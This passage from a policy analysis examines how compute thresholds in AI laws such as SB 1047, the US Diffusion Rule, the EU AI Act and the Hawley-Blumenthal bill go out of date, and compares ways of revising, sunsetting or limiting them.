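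In the EU, the waiting periods for a delegated act total about four months after the draft is published, or seven if the Parliament or the Council asks for more time. Standards bodies are slower, although revising a standard is easier than writing one. SAE published its levels of driving automation in January 2014 and revised them in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, an average of 29 months between editions. Companies are the fastest. Anthropic revised its policy about every five weeks between February and July 2026.

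### One threshold, seven routes

In the earlier example, a threshold has fivefold headroom and the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, so a model passes the threshold after about 13 months. The threshold is then out of date until a new figure takes effect. If officials start work on the revision only when a model passes the threshold, it stays out of date for the whole procedure. If they start earlier, the delay is shorter by the length of their head start.

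| Route | Months needed | Largest model by then, if work starts when a model passes the threshold | Months out of date if work starts 6 months before that | Months out of date if work starts the day the threshold takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own revision | 1 | 1.1 times the old threshold | 0 | 0 |
| US emergency rule, figure already chosen | 1 | 1.1 times | 0 | 0 |
| EU delegated act, full objection period | 7 | 2.4 times | 1 | 0 |
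| US rule, brisk | 8 | 2.7 times | 2 | 0 |
| California act | 12 | 4.5 times | 6 | 0 |
| Technical standard | 29 | 38 times | 23 | 16 |
| US rule, auditors' average | 48 | 410 times | 42 | 35 |

Starting a revision early removes the delay for every route that takes less than 13 months. It doesn't remove the delay for a standard or a slow rule, because a model passes the old threshold before the committee or agency finishes.

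Starting early creates a different problem because officials have to choose the new threshold before they know how large models will be when it takes effect. Suppose an agency proposes a threshold five times the size of the current largest model and finishes in eight months. By then the largest model has grown 2.7-fold, so the new threshold is only 1.8 times its size and lasts about five months. If a committee chose the same multiple on the first day of a 29-month revision, a model would pass the threshold 16 months before publication.

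The agency can instead allow for growth before the rule takes effect. To have fivefold headroom on that day, it should propose a threshold about 14 times the current largest model. The forecast is fairly safe over eight months, because Epoch AI's estimated growth of 4 to 6 times a year implies that the largest model will grow between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. Over four years, the same rates imply growth of between 256-fold and 1,296-fold. The high end is about five times the low end, so the uncertainty is as large as the headroom.

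These figures apply to a threshold meant to stay above the frontier. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger goes out of date more slowly. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a dangerous ability every year, the right threshold falls by about a third in eight months and 16-fold in four years, far less than the 410-fold change for a frontier threshold. But delay does more harm with a danger threshold, because one that is too high lets a developer publish weights that nobody has tested, while a frontier threshold that is too low puts harmless models through an unnecessary stage.

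Thresholds often go unrevised even when the procedure for changing them is quick. The Commission did not change its 10^25 threshold for two years, though a delegated act takes at most seven months once the draft is published. The Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), sent to the group that wrote California's frontier AI report, described numerical thresholds as especially likely to become obsolete. Several laws and bills have therefore tried to set dates for revision or have it start automatically.

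### SB 1047 and a fixed date for the handover

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a deadline for officials to revise its thresholds. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations and covered models fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or more. By 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to replace both figures by regulation, and then update them every year. If the agency adopted nothing, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did.

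A yearly update suits a threshold that lasts 13 months. However, the agency had to fit the definition to models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, rather than to models at the frontier, and to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm. As algorithms improve, those instructions would favor a lower threshold, but another part of the bill would have made a lower threshold useless.

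To be covered, a new model also had to cost more than $100 million to train at the market price of cloud computing. The agency could not change that amount, as Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, pointed out, and it rose with inflation. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, and compute per dollar then improved by 49 per cent a year, Epoch AI's estimate for chips, the same money would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 operations by 2027. Cutting the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would then have covered no extra models, because every model below 3.3 × 10^26 would have cost too little. Raising it above 3.3 × 10^26 would still have removed models from coverage, so in practice the agency could only loosen the law.

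An earlier version, which the state Senate passed in May 2024, would instead have widened automatically. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so smaller models would have met that description as algorithms improved, without any amendment. *Legal Considerations* explains that legislators replaced this clause with the cost floor, which narrowed the bill, after critics said the bill would stifle innovation. A weakness of the earlier clause is that somebody has to work out how much compute now matches 2024 performance, and if the statute names no one to do it, a company can challenge whatever figure an agency produces.

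SB 1047 would have required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve each of the agency's regulations. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have dismissed them at will. One seat was for the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a regulated company. The most likely failure was that companies would persuade a governor to loosen the threshold. The governor could have done this by changing the board's majority, without a vote on the law.

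### The Diffusion Rule and the strongest open model

The Diffusion Rule's threshold adjusted automatically. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with a presumption of refusal for most destinations. It did not restrict access through apps and APIs, so it controlled where companies stored weights, not who could use the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless described the aim as spreading these models "in a structured, staged manner".

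The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest published one, since nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

The licensing threshold, N, is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the strongest published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Suppose the strongest published model performs like a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 then needs no licence, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 does. If another company publishes a model that performs like one trained with 6 × 10^26, the 5 × 10^26 model no longer needs a licence, and no official has to vote on the change.

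Tying the threshold to the strongest published weights gives power to whoever publishes them, in any country. A Chinese laboratory could have loosened an American control by putting a model online. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and the Energy Department were to determine which closed models fell below the threshold, but exporters could also classify their own models using published guidance. If officials had let that guidance fall behind, companies that wanted to export would have decided whether their own models were weak enough to be exempt, and the control would have loosened.

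The formula could also lower the threshold, though never below 10^26. N is the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and better algorithms reduce it. The rule did not specify whose algorithms to assume, so a laboratory with secret methods and a regulator who knew only public ones could have calculated different values of N.

The formula has not been tested in practice. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) marks it as defunct. The formula would fit an early stage of a release law quite well, because a model could stay with selected partners only while it was clearly stronger than anything the public could download. It would be a bad test for publishing weights, because each dangerous model whose weights were published would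 raise the threshold for the next.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. Training a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it has these capabilities, so the definition stays current even as the number becomes outdated. Schuett and colleagues expect principles to be adaptable in this way, but the Commission has to decide which models match the most advanced ones. If it doesn't, companies will keep using the old number because they can't calculate anything else.

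US chemicals law makes the regulator's knowledge the threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals already in use, and a company needs clearance to make any chemical not on it. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a definition of frontier models could work similarly, with models no longer covered once officials understand them. Under staged release, a model with unfamiliar abilities would go first to selected partners and move to the next stage when the regulator added those abilities to its list. The regulator would gain a lot of power, and an understaffed one would stop adding to the list, leaving harmless models limited to selected partners.

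### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Congress's approval

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require Congress to approve any change to its threshold. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before giving anyone outside the company access, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

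A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, like any other act. The drafters had little choice but to use one if they wanted Congress to decide, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule the executive by a vote that never reaches the president. Changing the threshold would therefore take longer than an ordinary amendment, since the department has to complete a rule before Congress begins, and even a quick rule would take eight months.

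Under the Hawley-Blumenthal text, the threshold stays at 10^26 unless Congress acts, whereas under the computer export limits the president's new figure took effect unless Congress stopped it. Either chamber, the president or a committee chair who declines to schedule a vote could keep 10^26 in place, so a bill to change it would most likely fail through neglect. The developers of all 34 new models forecast to pass that figure in 2028 would then have to go through the programme.

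Companies would press Congress for a higher threshold, as computer makers did. A proposal to lower it would also need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, but no such lobby would support it. A release law could instead treat the two directions differently. A regulator's decision to tighten the boundary before open weights could take effect at once and lapse unless the legislature confirmed it, while a decision to loosen it would wait for approval. The legislature's inaction would then leave weights unpublished, which it can correct later.

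### Sunset dates

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would end after seven years. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. Those reports would give legislators a reason to look at the threshold, but the sunset would come much too late to keep it current, because a threshold with fivefold headroom would need replacing six times before the programme ended.

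A sunset clause gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. The legal protections behind the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse lapsed in 2025, although few people in Congress opposed them. If a release law lapsed in the same way, a developer could publish model weights during the gap, and renewing the law would not undo the release.

A safer statute would let each threshold lapse after 12 months and, until officials set a new one, bar developers from publishing the weights of any model above the old one without individual permission. Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for timely revisions. They would also have a reason to accept almost any new threshold quickly, which would give officials room to set a bad one, so the law would still need to limit how far a threshold can move.

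### Limits on how far an agency may move a threshold

Legislators who let an agency update a definition usually worry that it will extend the law far beyond what they meant. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a purpose clause, which might limit updates to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or to models that substantially increase a named risk. An agency bound by such a clause could not lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 to reach ordinary chatbots. Courts would gain power, because a company that disliked an update would ask a judge whether it served the purpose.

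A numerical limit is easier to apply. A statute might allow the agency to change a threshold by no more than a factor of two in a year. That prevents sudden tightening, but it's too strict for a threshold meant to follow the frontier. If the training compute of the largest model grows 4.5-fold a year while the threshold can only double, the gap between them widens 2.25-fold a year and more than elevenfold in three years. A limit of fivefold a year on increases would keep pace with current growth. A limit of twofold or threefold on decreases would be enough for a danger threshold, unless researchers found a training method that needed much less compute.

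Limits on the kind of change an agency can make cause more trouble than limits on its size. SB 1047 let the agency change only the compute figures. *Legal Considerations* warns that, since *Loper Bright*, an agency with such a narrow power might be unable to respond to a breakthrough by using a measure other than training compute. That would matter if compute becomes a worse guide, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, and it supports the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to allow for a new metric. The EU's legislators partly did so by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold. A broader grant brings back the risk of overreach. A purpose clause limits that risk better than a numerical limit, such as a factor of two, which can't be applied to a change from 10^26 operations to a 60 per cent test score.

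### Temporary emergency orders

An emergency order lets an official impose a restriction first and justify it afterwards. *Legal Considerations* treats the "good cause" exception as the usual US route, and notes that Congress can also write a special exception into a statute. Whoever signs the order holds the power, and the obvious risk is that they will suddenly tighten restrictions on weak evidence. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is the nearest example in AI, although officials soon lifted the controls.

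US drug law has a more developed model. When a new drug appears to be an imminent hazard, the attorney general can ban it temporarily after 30 days' notice. The ban ends after two years, with one possible one-year extension, unless officials complete the ordinary procedure first. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. The order should have ended by early 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly, then made the ban permanent in July 2025. The ban may well have been the right policy, but it remained temporary for more than seven years.

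The same could happen to an AI model held back by emergency order, since no official wants to be the one who lifted a restriction just before an attack. An expiry date helps only if the agency can't reissue the order and the order lasts long enough for the ordinary procedure to finish. Even a fast US rule takes eight months, so a 60-day order would lapse half a year before a permanent restriction could replace it, and the developer could publish the model's weights in the meantime.
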